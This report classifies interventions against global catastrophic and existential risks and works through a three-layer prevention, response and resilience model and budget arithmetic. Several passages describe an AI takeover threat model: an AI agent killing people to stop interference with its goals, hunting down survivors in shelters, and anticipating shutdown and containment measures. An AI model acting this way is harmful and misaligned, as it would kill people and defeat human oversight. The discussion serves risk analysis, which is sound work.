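# Classifying interventions against catastrophic risks: cross-cutting or risk-specific, prevention or recovery, direct work or capacity-building

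## The three distinctions

An intervention against catastrophic risk is a project, policy or piece of research meant to make a worldwide disaster less likely or less harmful. Examples include asteroid searches, grain stores, pandemic drills and courses for diplomats. Such different interventions are hard to compare one by one, so people who work on these risks sort them into types before deciding which deserve money and effort. They ask how many risks an intervention addresses, at what stage of a disaster it acts, and whether it lowers a risk itself or makes later work more effective. These questions are part of macrostrategy, the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-term prospects.

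### Catastrophes and existential risks

A global catastrophe is an event that does worldwide damage severe enough that it might threaten civilisation. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This is close to the definition in the Global Priorities Project's report *Existential Risk* (2017). An event that left some survivors but no chance of ever rebuilding a society would also be an existential catastrophe.

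Asteroids show the difference between a global catastrophe and extinction. By a rule of thumb from the US National Academy of Sciences, an asteroid 1.5 kilometres across would probably kill a tenth of the world's population, and one about 10 kilometres across would kill everyone.

Most cases are less clear, because a catastrophe that leaves survivors could still lead to extinction later. No event in the last few thousand years has killed more than a fifth of humanity, so it is very hard to know how civilisation would cope with one that did. One disaster might set off others, and a society that recovers might be weaker when the next shock comes. The Global Priorities Project raises all these possibilities and stays neutral on whether recovery is likely. GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), which explains the assumptions behind the Open Philanthropy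 Project's work in this area, raises the worry that a bad enough catastrophe could change civilisation's long-term course for the worse, with extinction as the extreme case.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known reason for caring where the line falls. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Most people, he believed, see it the other way round. The Global Priorities Project, which quotes the passage, points out that Parfit seems to assume the surviving 1% would eventually recover. Anyone who accepts both the argument and the assumption has a reason to care about interventions that save few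 lives, such as a refuge, provided that the people saved are the ones who keep humanity going.

### Where the distinctions come from

In *Improving long-run civilisational robustness*, posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, Ryan Carey complained that people who try to protect civilisation usually study one kind of catastrophe at a time. He granted that this builds concrete knowledge, but argued that some substantial risks are probably still unanticipated and that thinking about resilience in general may reveal measures the one-risk approach misses. He compared this to computer security, where several small failures, each harmless alone, can combine to allow an intrusion. An administrator who keeps backups and can restart a system in a safe offline mode has some protection without knowing which attack is coming.

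Carey then listed measures under identification, mitigation and recovery, from prediction contests and better cooperation between nations to underground shelters and settlements on Mars. A short comment under the forum version gave finer categories. The commenter agreed that work on several risks at once was worth doing, but thought asteroids, AI and synthetic biology were so different that many of the more effective interventions would be specific to one risk. The commenter also separated prevention from response and recovery, and work that reduces risk directly from work that makes later efforts more effective.

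The Global Priorities Project report defines the same three distinctions in a box headed "Types of interventions to reduce existential risk". It also used them to check for overlooked categories. While narrowing 107 proposals to three, it kept two that had just missed an early cut, because each represented a category that would otherwise have been missing from the list.

### One risk or several

A risk-specific intervention addresses a single risk, while a cross-cutting intervention reduces several at once. The Global Priorities Project gives geoengineering governance as an example of the first and stockpiles of food and medicine as an example of the second. Organisations can also divide their work this way. In a May 2022 comment on *Focus on Civilizational Resilience over Cause Areas*, Ian David Moss described the Centre for Long Term Resilience, which lobbies the UK government about extreme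 risks. Two of its three divisions dealt with AI and biosecurity, and the third with how government identifies, assesses and reduces extreme risks of every kind.

Whether an intervention is cross-cutting or risk-specific is a matter of degree, and depends on how finely one divides up risks. Carey listed surveillance of potential terrorists as a general measure, even though it seems specific to terrorism, because a malicious actor could attack civilisation in many different ways. He conceded that this choice was partly subjective.

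Solar radiation management, a form of geoengineering, raises the same difficulty. It cools the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space, most likely with particles in the stratosphere. It could limit extreme climate change, but if a thick veil of particles were in place and the programme stopped for more than a few months, temperatures would rise rapidly. Governing the technique well therefore reduces two risks. "Risk-specific" is still a fair label because the two are so closely tied, but counting them separately would not be a mistake.

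### Before, during and after

Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. Response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global once it has started. Endurance means surviving the aftermath while the environment is still hostile, and recovery means rebuilding a flourishing civilisation afterwards.

Interventions against an engineered pandemic can act at all four stages. Better laboratory security lowers the chance that the pathogen escapes. If it escapes, an international network that identifies outbreaks quickly can help contain it. If containment fails, stocks of food and medicine keep people alive while the disease spreads, and survivors with access to the right technical knowledge can rebuild faster. The Global Priorities Project describes these stages as points in time, so they come in order, though one intervention may act at several of them. For some risks, the later stages may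 hardly exist. The commenter on Carey's post named AI and asteroids as cases where there might be no chance of recovery.

Authors draw the boundaries differently. The Global Priorities Project's definition of prevention includes anything that makes a disaster less likely to become existential. Taken literally, that would cover a food stockpile, which is meant to keep a disaster from becoming existential. Prevention and recovery don't overlap if prevention ends when the catastrophe starts.

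"Resilience" is more confusing because sources define it differently. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience*, an overview of the field for people choosing a career, uses the word narrowly, for the chance that civilisation survives a catastrophe or that people rebuild it. *How Engineers can Contribute to Civilisation Resilience* uses it more broadly, to include lowering the chance that a catastrophe starts. The Global Priorities Project falls in between, counting response, endurance and recovery as aspects of resilience. Because the broad usage makes prevention part of resilience, this report uses the narrow one to keep the two distinct. Resilience here means endurance and recovery, and response is a separate category.

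### Direct work and capacity-building

Direct work lowers a risk by itself, while capacity-building lowers risk only by making later direct work larger or better. Some writers call direct work "object-level" and capacity-building "meta-level".

The distinction between direct work and capacity-building is a spectrum, which the Global Priorities Project illustrates with nuclear weapons. Dismantling warheads is at the direct end, advocating smaller stockpiles or training people to disarm weapons safely is somewhere in the middle, and advocating more research into existential risk is at the far end. The further an intervention is from direct work, the more other people have to act before it reduces risk. An engineer can dismantle a warhead without anyone else. An advocate of smaller stockpiles needs a government to agree and then an engineer to do the dismantling. An advocate of research needs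 a funder, a researcher, a useful finding, and someone with the power to act on it.

A project's direct work can be separated from its capacity-building by imagining that everyone stopped working on the risk the day after the project ended. Whatever reduction in risk remained would be the direct part. Dismantling a warhead would still have reduced the risk, but training a diplomat who never used the training would not. The Global Priorities Project likewise says that capacity-building is valuable only because it enables direct work in future. It can still be worthwhile, since a small group may achieve more by improving how a much larger pool of money is spent than by acting alone.

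### Eight interventions

The table applies all three distinctions to eight proposals. The labels for stockpiles and geoengineering in the risks column come from the Global Priorities Project. The other labels follow from the definitions above, and some are debatable.

| Intervention | Risks covered | Stage | Direct or capacity-building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid deflection | Risk-specific | Prevention | Direct |
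| Exercises for engineered pandemics | Risk-specific | Response | Mostly capacity-building |
| Food stockpiles | Cross-cutting | Resilience (endurance) | Direct |
| Refuges | Cross-cutting | Resilience (endurance, then recovery) | Direct |
| A record of recovery knowledge | Cross-cutting | Resilience (recovery) | Direct |
| A UN office for existential risk | Cross-cutting | Several, chiefly prevention and response | Capacity-building |
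| Training diplomats | Cross-cutting | Several, chiefly prevention | Capacity-building |
| Governance of solar geoengineering research | Risk-specific | Prevention | Mostly capacity-building |

The labels depend on the exact form of the proposal. "Asteroid deflection" in the table means carrying out a deflection mission. For objects more than a few kilometres across, the Global Priorities Project knew of no feasible method in 2017, so the only work available was research, which is capacity-building. Similarly, storing grain in a warehouse is direct work, but the stockpiling proposal that the authors considered was an international agreement on how much to store and where. That is capacity-building, because the agreement protects nobody until governments fill the warehouses.

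Capacity-building is also hard to assign to a stage, because its stage depends on the direct work it later makes possible. The proposed UN office would support the study of existential risks and connect researchers with the agencies that coordinate between states. It would also raise the alarm if a new danger appeared suddenly. Most of this work would help prevention, but raising the alarm would be part of response.

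The classification of geoengineering governance includes the word "mostly" because the proposal covers research and leaves deployment for later. Outdoor experiments are unlikely to endanger humanity, so rules for them avert little existential risk directly. The Global Priorities Project expects the benefit to come from learning more about the technique and from starting a process that could lead to proper rules for its use.

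### Two hard cases

Pandemic exercises range from table-top exercises, in which officials talk through what each would do at every point of an imagined outbreak, to full-scale exercises, in which responders deploy with their equipment. These exercises practise response, but the Global Priorities Project, which recommended international exercises for severe engineered pandemics, thought their main impact would be to raise awareness of how prepared the world was. As a precedent, it cited the US government's decision in 2002 to buy enough smallpox vaccine for every American citizen, partly because an exercise had exposed poor preparation.

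The vaccine purchase was direct work. The exercise made the purchase more likely, which is capacity-building. But a full-scale exercise also gives responders practice, which would help them in a real outbreak even if the exercise didn't influence policy. So the label depends on the kind of exercise and on which effect is larger. Table-top exercises, the more common form, seem to be mostly capacity-building.

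Research that solves a problem while training the people who solve it is even harder to classify. The Global Priorities Project counts research into ways of reducing risk as capacity-building, but it argues for commissioning more reports both because a report may improve the best available strategy and because the organisation that drafts it gains knowledge and skill. Suppose a team works out how to produce food without sunlight, for use after a supervolcanic eruption. Storing the instructions where survivors can find them would be direct work on resilience. If two of the team's members then moved on to pandemic preparedness and did that well, the project would also have built capacity for a different risk.

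A single label for such a project hides part of its value. It is better to classify each effect separately or, if a table has room for only one label, to choose the one that fits the effect that does the most good. Two people who agree on every fact about a project may still label it differently, because they expect different amounts of later work from the people it trained. The training has no value if that work never happens, and the Global Priorities Project warns that too many reports "end up gathering dust in cabinets".

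### The claim that the categories go together

In principle, an intervention could fall into any combination of these categories, but the Global Priorities Project claims that the distinctions are correlated in practice. Prevention tends to be risk-specific because it has to target the process that creates a particular risk. A method for deflecting asteroids, for example, does nothing about pathogens. Resilience tends to be cross-cutting because many disasters have similar consequences. A nuclear war and a supervolcanic eruption could both cool the planet and ruin harvests, and stored food would help after either.

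The commenter on Carey's post made the same claim about prevention and recovery, and suggested that response might fall between them. The commenter added that capacity-building is also more often cross-cutting than direct work is. This is probably because an institution or a trained official can turn to whichever risk proves most serious, while an asteroid deflection mission can address only one.

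These are tendencies, and exceptions are easy to find. Pandemic exercises and geoengineering governance each build capacity for a narrow purpose. Better cooperation between nations is preventive, yet it could lower the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and badly governed technologies.

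## Prevention, response and resilience

Sorting interventions by stage shows when each one acts, but not how valuable it is. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) turned the stages into a probability model that partly addresses the question of value. They note that harmful events with some unprecedented feature happen all the time, yet nearly all of them carry essentially no risk of extinction. They attribute this to three layers of defence that a harmful process must get past before it can cause human extinction.

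Prevention stops most harmful processes early, because people usually avoid and discourage whatever hurts them. To harm large numbers of people, a process must either need little human help or get around this avoidance. People may then recognise the harm and cooperate to limit it. To do global damage, the process must obstruct this response or have too much momentum for anyone to stop. Even then, a few survivors might rebuild, because people live all over the planet, and some are out of contact for months at a time or have several years of food stored. This last layer, resilience, fails only if a global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents the survivors from ever recovering.

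For any one risk over a fixed period, say until 2100, the model uses three probabilities:

- c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe.
- g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has started.
- e is the probability that the global catastrophe leads to human extinction, given that it has happened.

The probability of extinction from that risk is p = c × g × e. Because g and e are conditional probabilities, the formula holds even if the layers are not independent.

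### How a risk gets past each layer

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify risks by how each layer fails. Every risk therefore belongs to three classes, one for its origin, one for how it grows and one for its endgame, meaning how it finally reaches everyone.

"Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction" classifies risks by their origin. Natural risks, such as asteroids, begin outside human control. The other categories depend on how many people it takes to cause the harm, and whether those people foresee or intend it. If a small group doesn't know of the danger, the risk is unseen. If the group foresees the harm but doesn't intend it, the risk is an accident, and if it wants the harm, the risk is malicious. When large numbers of people do damage without knowing it, as they did for decades by burning fossil fuels, the risk is latent. It is a commons risk if they know about the damage but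 can't coordinate to stop, and a conflict risk if they harm one another deliberately, as in war. The paper puts the boundary between small and large groups at roughly a hundred thousand to a million people, but suggests that most plausible risks need far fewer people or far more.

The way a risk grows determines how much time there is to respond. A "large" risk is global almost as soon as the damage begins. A leverage risk grows enormously in one or a few steps, usually through a system that concentrates power, such as the chain of command for nuclear weapons. There are few chances to intervene, but blocking a single step could be enough. A cascading risk, such as an epidemic, grows through many moderate steps and leaves the most room for response. The recommended measures for cascading risks are early detection, emergency capacity that is always ready, and plans that the disaster itself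 can't disable, such as printed instructions for a power cut.

In the endgame, a ubiquity risk reaches everywhere people could live, as a deadly gamma-ray burst might. A vector risk travels with people, like a pathogen that spreads for a long time before causing symptoms. An agency risk involves someone deliberately trying to reach everyone. Extinction can also come more slowly. A habitat risk ruins the environment people depend on, and a capability risk destroys some ability that a society needs for long-term survival.

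Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply the scheme to five examples.

| Example | Origin (prevention fails) | Scaling (response fails) | Endgame (resilience fails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pathogen | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid strike causes an impact winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm triggers nuclear war and a nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
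| A proxy war escalates to nuclear war and civilisation never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
| Unexpectedly rapid learning produces an AI agent that kills people to stop them interfering with its goals | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

Nuclear wars can call for different interventions even when they involve the same weapons. A more reliable warning system could prevent a war that starts with a false alarm, and stored food could help people survive the nuclear winter that follows. Neither would do much about a nuclear war that escalated from a proxy war and left survivors with enough to eat but unable to rebuild. Diplomacy and preserved knowledge of how to rebuild look more useful in that case.

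The AI example, which was called unseen because nobody in 2020 knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave this way, is now dated. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* reports that hundreds of AI researchers have since signed a statement that places extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Developers who know of the danger and carry on without intending harm would be creating an accident risk. Prevention would then depend less on discovering the danger and more on building safeguards against it. "Unseen" would still fit if the developers were largely unaware of the danger, even if other people had noticed it.

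### The halving rule

Suppose a risk has a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe (c = 0.2). The catastrophe would have an even chance of becoming global (g = 0.5), and a global catastrophe of this kind would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of ending in extinction (e = 0.01). The probability that this risk causes extinction is then p = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in a thousand.

Halving any one of the three factors halves p, to 0.0005, but equal absolute cuts have unequal effects. Lowering c by 0.1 reduces p by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0005, while lowering g by 0.1 reduces it by only 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002. Lowering e by just 0.005, or half a percentage point, reduces p by 0.0005, as much as lowering c by ten percentage points. Ranking interventions by how many percentage points they take off a factor would therefore undervalue resilience in this case.

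A better question is how many times a given sum of money could halve each factor. After n halvings, p falls to p/2ⁿ, however they are divided among the layers. Smaller improvements count as fractions of a halving, so reducing g from 0.5 to 0.4 is about a third of one.

The rule compares ways of reducing a single risk, so it doesn't show which risk to work on. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that the most worrying risks are those with a realistic chance of getting past all three layers, but more money wouldn't necessarily do the most good there.

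### Small budgets and large ones

Whether to concentrate money on one layer or spread it depends on how quickly further improvements become more expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first halving of c costs $1 million, the first halving of g costs $3 million and the first halving of e costs $4 million, and that each later halving of the same quantity costs twice as much as the one before.

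With a budget of $3 million, the best choice is to spend everything on prevention, which halves c twice and reduces p from 0.001 to 0.00025. An equal split would pay for only one halving of c and part of a halving in each of the other layers.

Spending $15 million on prevention alone would buy four halvings and reduce p to about 0.00006. But $14 million spread across all three layers would buy five halvings (three of c, one of g and one of e) and reduce p to about 0.00003. The exact costs don't matter, as long as each layer has diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that defence in depth, which means funding all three layers, tends to be best if and only if the total budget is relatively large.

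A small donor's best choice depends on what everyone together spends on the risk. Suppose other people have already paid for three halvings of c and one of g. The next halving would cost $8 million for c, $6 million for g and $4 million for e, so a donor with $4 million would do best to put all of it into resilience. The world would still be defending in depth, even though this donor funded only one layer.

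Nuclear philanthropy may spend far more on prevention than on response and resilience. Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom* separates work that acts before the first use of a nuclear weapon from work that acts afterwards, which includes response, such as keeping a limited nuclear war from escalating, and resilience, such as food production in a nuclear winter. Founders Pledge, which researches and makes grants on behalf of donors, searched a database of peace and security grants and found that the later work received at most a thirtieth of the money, even when doubtful cases were counted. A commenter on the forum version, *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom*, guessed that response and resilience might each receive a hundredth as much as prevention, because much of the research on the effects of nuclear war is meant to help prevent one.

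The figure of a thirtieth leaves out government work, such as US military planning for what to do if deterrence fails, because Founders Pledge couldn't measure it. The commenter also warned that a neglected layer isn't necessarily good value. Donors may be avoiding response because even its first halving is expensive. Founders Pledge thinks politics and public image explain some of the gap. It also points out that we have too little experience of nuclear war to know whether limiting one would be harder than preventing one.

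### Asteroids and hostile AI

When a factor is close to 1, halving it may be much harder than halving a small probability, and the layer may not be worth funding. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of large asteroids. Scanning the sky and deflecting asteroids would lower c, and securing food production would lower e. But a large asteroid that causes a catastrophe will almost certainly cause a global one, so g is close to 1, and there seems to be little anyone could do to lower it. They would therefore spend nothing on response and divide the money between prevention and resilience.

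Size also matters. An asteroid 1.5 kilometres across would probably leave billions of survivors who needed food. For one about 10 kilometres across, e is also close to 1, so only prevention would help. This difference may explain why the forum commenter on Carey's post thought an asteroid might leave no chance of recovery, while Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend work on food.

An AI agent that wanted everyone dead could also defeat resilience because, unlike a pathogen, it could look for people in remote shelters and anticipate their plans for survival. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that a loss of control would probably be permanent, which would give an AI billions of years to carry out whatever it intended. People who survived its first attack might therefore be killed later.

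In the worked case, raising e from 0.01 to 1 would raise p from 0.001 to 0.1. Prevention would also become a hundred times more valuable in absolute terms, because lowering c by 0.1 would then reduce p by 0.05.

Not everyone accepts that e is so high. In the Scientific American article, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, argues that it wouldn't be easy for AI to kill everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also suggest that isolated underground refuges with a permanent crew might provide some resilience against hostile agents as well as pathogens. But even if some people survived, an AI that kept permanent control over them could still have destroyed humanity's potential, which would be an existential catastrophe without extinction.

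Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* conflicts less with this view than its call for more spending on resilience to AI suggests. Most of its proposals would act after a dangerous system is released but before it could overpower humanity. They include dependable ways of shutting a system down, plans for containing it, and training to help key officials resist bribery and blackmail. Under the definitions of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, this is mostly response, because it aims to stop the system from gaining power worldwide and its value doesn't depend on anyone surviving a successful takeover.

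Founders Pledge also expects these measures to be more tractable than prevention, because competition between companies and between states makes it harder to keep dangerous systems from being released. That is a reason to look at g, but Founders Pledge does not estimate how far the measures would lower it. The shutdown and containment measures would also have to work against a system that might expect them.

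### Why prevention is usually narrow and resilience broad

The Global Priorities Project claims that prevention tends to be risk-specific and resilience cross-cutting. The layers help to explain this claim, because disasters differ more in how they start than in the problems they leave for survivors.

The five examples fit this pattern only loosely. No two have the same origin, but the asteroid and the false alarm have the same endgame. The examples are also weak evidence because they were chosen to illustrate the classes. A better reason to expect the pattern is that new technologies keep adding ways for a disaster to start, while survivors always need food, water, shelter and enough knowledge to rebuild.

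Response probably falls somewhere in between. Plans for containing an engineered pathogen and methods for limiting a nuclear war are each specific to one risk, but good communication between governments could help with both.

The pattern has clear exceptions. Some prevention is cross-cutting because it acts on a cause that several risks share. Restricting access to dangerous information, for example, could stop many kinds of attack by malicious groups. Better safety rules at institutions that do hazardous work could reduce accidents in several technologies, along with risks that nobody has noticed yet. Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect by making organisations pay for the dangers they create.

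Resilience measures can also be specific to one risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include under resilience research on a treatment that would stop a pandemic disease from being fatal, but such a treatment might work against only one disease. Founders Pledge calls resilience to AI "threat-agnostic". The term fits general disaster preparedness, but a mechanism for shutting down an AI system would be useless in a pandemic. Even food stores, the standard example of a cross-cutting measure, would do little against a toxin that filled the atmosphere or an agent that hunted down survivors.

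Work to prevent one kind of existential risk can also prevent less severe disasters of the same kind. The Global Priorities Project observes that many existential risks begin in much the same way as smaller and more frequent disasters. For example, a laboratory that improves its security against an extinction-level pathogen will probably also have fewer ordinary leaks.

### What the formula leaves out

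The formula covers only extinction, so it leaves out deaths in catastrophes that humanity survives. In the worked case, the probability of a global catastrophe is c × g = 0.1. Halving c or g lowers it to 0.05, but halving e leaves it at 0.1, even though all three changes have the same effect on p. If such a catastrophe killed a billion people, halving c or g would save an average of 50 million lives that the halving rule leaves out. Halving c would also prevent catastrophes that would have stayed local.

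This is a strong reason to prefer prevention when the costs are similar. The Global Priorities Project similarly observes that prevention usually means much less total harm. Baum (2018) warns that a focus on resilience shouldn't lead people to neglect chances to make catastrophes less likely. He also thinks that researchers on global catastrophes have often neglected resilience, partly because they come from fields that pay little attention to it.

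Resilience work can also save many lives, but some kinds save far more than others. A food stockpile would feed people even in catastrophes that could not cause extinction. A record of how to rebuild industry might save few people at first, even if it greatly helped their descendants. The size of the correction also depends on the goal. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, distinguishes between minimising expected deaths and protecting humanity's long-term potential. Someone with the first goal should give c and g considerable extra weight, while someone who cares almost entirely about the second can stay closer to the halving rule.

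The focus on extinction also leaves out other existential catastrophes, which are beyond the paper's scope. Founders Pledge, in its work on AI, defines resilience as lowering the chance that a global catastrophe becomes existential, and e can easily be redefined as that chance. The arithmetic doesn't change, but e gets larger if some survivors would never recover.

Interactions between the layers cause more trouble. Halving c halves p only if g and e stay the same, and they may not. Suppose the risk in the worked case is an engineered pathogen, and that half of the 0.2 chance of a release comes from accidents and half from attacks. Accidental releases become global 30% of the time and attacks 70%, so g averages 0.5. If better laboratory security prevented every accident, c would fall to 0.1, but only attacks would be left and g would rise to 0.7. Then p would be 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.0007,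 instead of the 0.0005 that the rule gives. Treating accidents and attacks as separate risks avoids this error, which is a practical reason to classify risks by origin before doing the arithmetic.

A defence may also change how people behave. One objection to civil defence is that shelters and food stores could make nuclear war more likely by making it seem survivable. Suppose that civil defence halved e in the worked case but raised c from 0.2 to 0.25. The probability of extinction, p, would fall to 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.000625, but the probability of a global catastrophe would rise from 0.1 to 0.125. Someone trying to prevent extinction might accept this, but someone trying to minimise deaths might not.

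Founders Pledge takes the objection seriously but has two replies. Nuclear war could begin by accident or through unintended escalation, and people need some protection if it does. Civil defence might also make an attacker less certain of what its weapons would achieve, which could lower c. It is hard to say which effect would be larger because there is so little evidence on how nuclear wars start.

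Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't modelled interactions between layers or between risks, and explain that these can help or hurt. Traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment and so weaken resilience, but they might also accidentally make a malicious attack harder to carry out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't offer a way to adjust the formula for such effects.

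They also decline to say how to divide money between risks, but here they suggest a method. Each risk would have its own c, g and e, and an analyst would specify how each factor changed as spending on it increased. They call this extension straightforward, and the mathematics may be, but someone would still have to estimate how an extra million dollars would change every factor of every risk. They add that a full answer would also have to cover conditions, such as bad global governance, that weaken the defences against many risks at once.

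## When a cross-cutting intervention does more than a risk-specific one

The three-layer formula gives the probability of extinction from one risk. A food stockpile or an international agency might slightly lower this probability for several risks at once. To compare either with a risk-specific intervention such as a vaccine or an asteroid survey, a donor has to add up those small reductions. Which intervention does more depends heavily on whether one risk is much larger than the rest.

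### Adding up several risks

Suppose humanity faces several independent risks before some date, and that p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that each would cause extinction on its own. Humanity has to survive all of them, so the probability of survival is a product:

S = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

When the risks are small, the total risk is close to their sum. A measure then lowers the total by roughly the sum of the risks it covers multiplied by the fraction by which it cuts them. For example, if four risks add up to 5%, cutting each by a tenth lowers the total by about half a percentage point.

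In an invented case, four risks of 10%, 3%, 1% and 0.1% add up to 14.1%. A risk-specific measure that cuts the largest by a tenth, from 10% to 9%, lowers the total by about one percentage point. The table shows how large a proportional cut other measures would need to make to match that reduction.

| Risks the measure covers | Their sum | Cut needed to gain one point |
|---|---|---|
| The largest only | 10% | 10% |
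| All four | 14.1% | about 7% |
| All except the largest | 4.1% | about 24% |
| The 1% risk only | 1% | 100% |
| The 0.1% risk only | 0.1% | impossible |

To match a risk-specific measure, a cross-cutting measure that reaches the largest risk therefore has to be about 70% as strong against each risk as the specific measure is against its one target. If it misses the largest risk, it has to be more than twice as strong. These figures assume equal costs, and a measure at half the price would need only half the effect.

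The comparison changes if the risks are the same size. With four risks of 3.5% each, cutting one by a tenth does as much good as cutting all four by 2.5%, or the other three by 3.3%. So one dominant risk favours specific work, unless the cross-cutting measure also reduces that risk. Someone who thinks hostile AI is by far the largest danger has little reason to expect a food stockpile to do as much good as useful work on AI at the same price, but the case for the stockpile is much stronger for someone who sees many dangers of similar size.

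### How reductions in risk help one another

Adding up the risks is inaccurate when they are large. With two independent risks of 50%, the chance of surviving both is 25%. Removing one raises it to 50%, and removing the other as well raises it to 100%. The second removal adds twice as much as the first, because surviving one catastrophe is worth more to people who won't die in another.

When risks are large, reducing several can do more than eliminating one. Halving two independent 50% risks leaves a 75% chance of surviving each and a 56% chance of surviving both, compared with 50% if only one is removed. For two 2% risks, halving both gives a 98.01% chance of survival and removing one gives 98%, so the broader intervention has almost no advantage.

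The value of work on one risk also depends on what happens to the others. If one risk is 90% and another is 10%, removing the smaller raises the chance of survival only from 9% to 10%. If the larger risk had already been eliminated, the same work would raise it from 90% to 100%.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a fixed budget in such cases. They assume that each dollar spent on a risk adds a constant amount to the probability of surviving it. The first dollar then does the most good when spent on the risk with the lowest ratio of current survival probability to improvement per dollar. If humanity had a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% would give an overall survival probability of 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% would give 3.2%.

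Funding a risk raises its ratio, and once that ratio equals the next-lowest one, the two risks should share further funds. Suppose the survival probabilities for two risks are 50% and 60%, and $1 million adds one percentage point to either. The first $10 million should go to the risk with the 50% survival probability, and any further money should be split evenly. A budget of $20 million would bring both to 65%.

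To see whether people allocate money this way, Elga and colleagues asked participants to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk and dividing $100 million among three risks. In the first experiment, 783 people completed the task and passed an attention check. They correctly gave more money to risks that spending would reduce more, but they spread it too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, which framed the choices in terms of survival.

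A preference for spreading a budget evenly could make a cross-cutting measure seem attractive for a bad reason, though the experiment didn't offer participants such a measure. In a forum post about the paper, Elga quotes its advice to show decision-makers whole budgets, each labelled with its effect on overall risk, instead of separate projects. This format would suit cross-cutting work, whose benefits are hard to see in a list with one entry per risk.

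The mathematical point matters less at realistic levels of risk. The experiment used survival probabilities from 1% to 99%, and a commenter on the post replied that real extinction risks are probably all below 10%, where adding up the reductions works well. Elga largely agreed. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small improvement in the first is worth only 10% more than the same improvement in the second. The figures in the table are therefore nearly right, and using the exact product would barely change the 7% and would raise the 24% to about 26%.

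Independence is a more doubtful assumption. Forethought's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risk*, a list of open research questions, notes that averting one extinction risk is worth less when that risk is correlated with others. In the extreme case, two 50% risks always occur together or not at all. Removing one gains nothing, because the other would still kill everyone in the same cases. Removing both raises the chance of survival from 50% to 100%. If many risks come from the same failures of government or cooperation, a measure that addresses those failures could do more good than the table suggests.

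### How long a reduction lasts

People sometimes argue for cross-cutting work by saying that its effects last. A treaty or an agency might still reduce risk long after a particular weapon or pathogen has stopped being a threat. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad extended a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski that can be used to put a value on this advantage.

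In the simplest version, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, through the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of all the centuries humanity might survive is v(1 − r)/r. If r is 20%, that is only four times the value of one century.

If a measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and does nothing afterwards, the chance of surviving the century goes up by f × r. Surviving is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for the future, or v/r in total. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r = f × v. The risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk. When the risk is higher, the measure is more likely to save humanity, but the future it protects is worth proportionally less.

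A measure that cuts the risk by f in every century gains (v/r) × f/(1 − f). With r at 20% and f at 10%, that is about 0.56v, compared with 0.1v for a measure that makes the same cut for this century alone. A permanent cut of about 2% would be worth as much as a 10% cut for this century alone. Cross-cutting work would therefore have a large advantage if its effects really were permanent.

However, the measure doesn't have to be nearly permanent to have this advantage. In the same case, a 10% cut that lasted five centuries would gain 0.35v, nearly two-thirds of what a permanent cut would gain. Later centuries add little because humanity would probably not reach them. The gain is also smaller if the measure weakens over time. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord suggests modelling temporary effects with a curve that fades. If this measure lost half its effect every century, it would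 gain about 0.17v.

Cross-cutting measures may not last longer than risk-specific ones. Stored food is cross-cutting, but somebody has to keep replacing it. A safe design for one dangerous technology is risk-specific, but it could remain useful for as long as people use the technology. An agency with a broad mandate can move on to new dangers, but it can lose its funding or independence.

*High risk, low reward*, the later version of Thorstad's paper, accepts that institutions founded today might reduce risk for several centuries but doubts that they or their successors would survive for millions of years. Ord raises a different problem for claims of permanent improvement, that the improvement might have happened anyway. If another government would have founded the same agency 30 years later, the founders can take credit for only 30 years of its work, however long it survives.

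### If the dangerous period ends

Many people who think existential risk is high today expect it to fall. On this view, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, new technology has given humanity the power to destroy itself before it has learned to control that power. If humanity survives the next few centuries, it will be much safer.

The model gives very different results if risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century from then on. A world that reached the safer period would be worth about a thousand centuries, so reaching it would matter a great deal. The table compares measures that cut risk by a tenth for different lengths of time. The two figures for this century alone and the 0.56v come from Thorstad's papers, and the others follow from the same model.

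| How long the 10% cut lasts | Risk stays at 20% | Risk falls to 0.1% after two centuries |
|---|---|---|
| This century only | 0.1v | 16v |
| Two centuries | 0.18v | 32v |
| Ten centuries | 0.48v | 33v |
| Every century | 0.56v | 107v |

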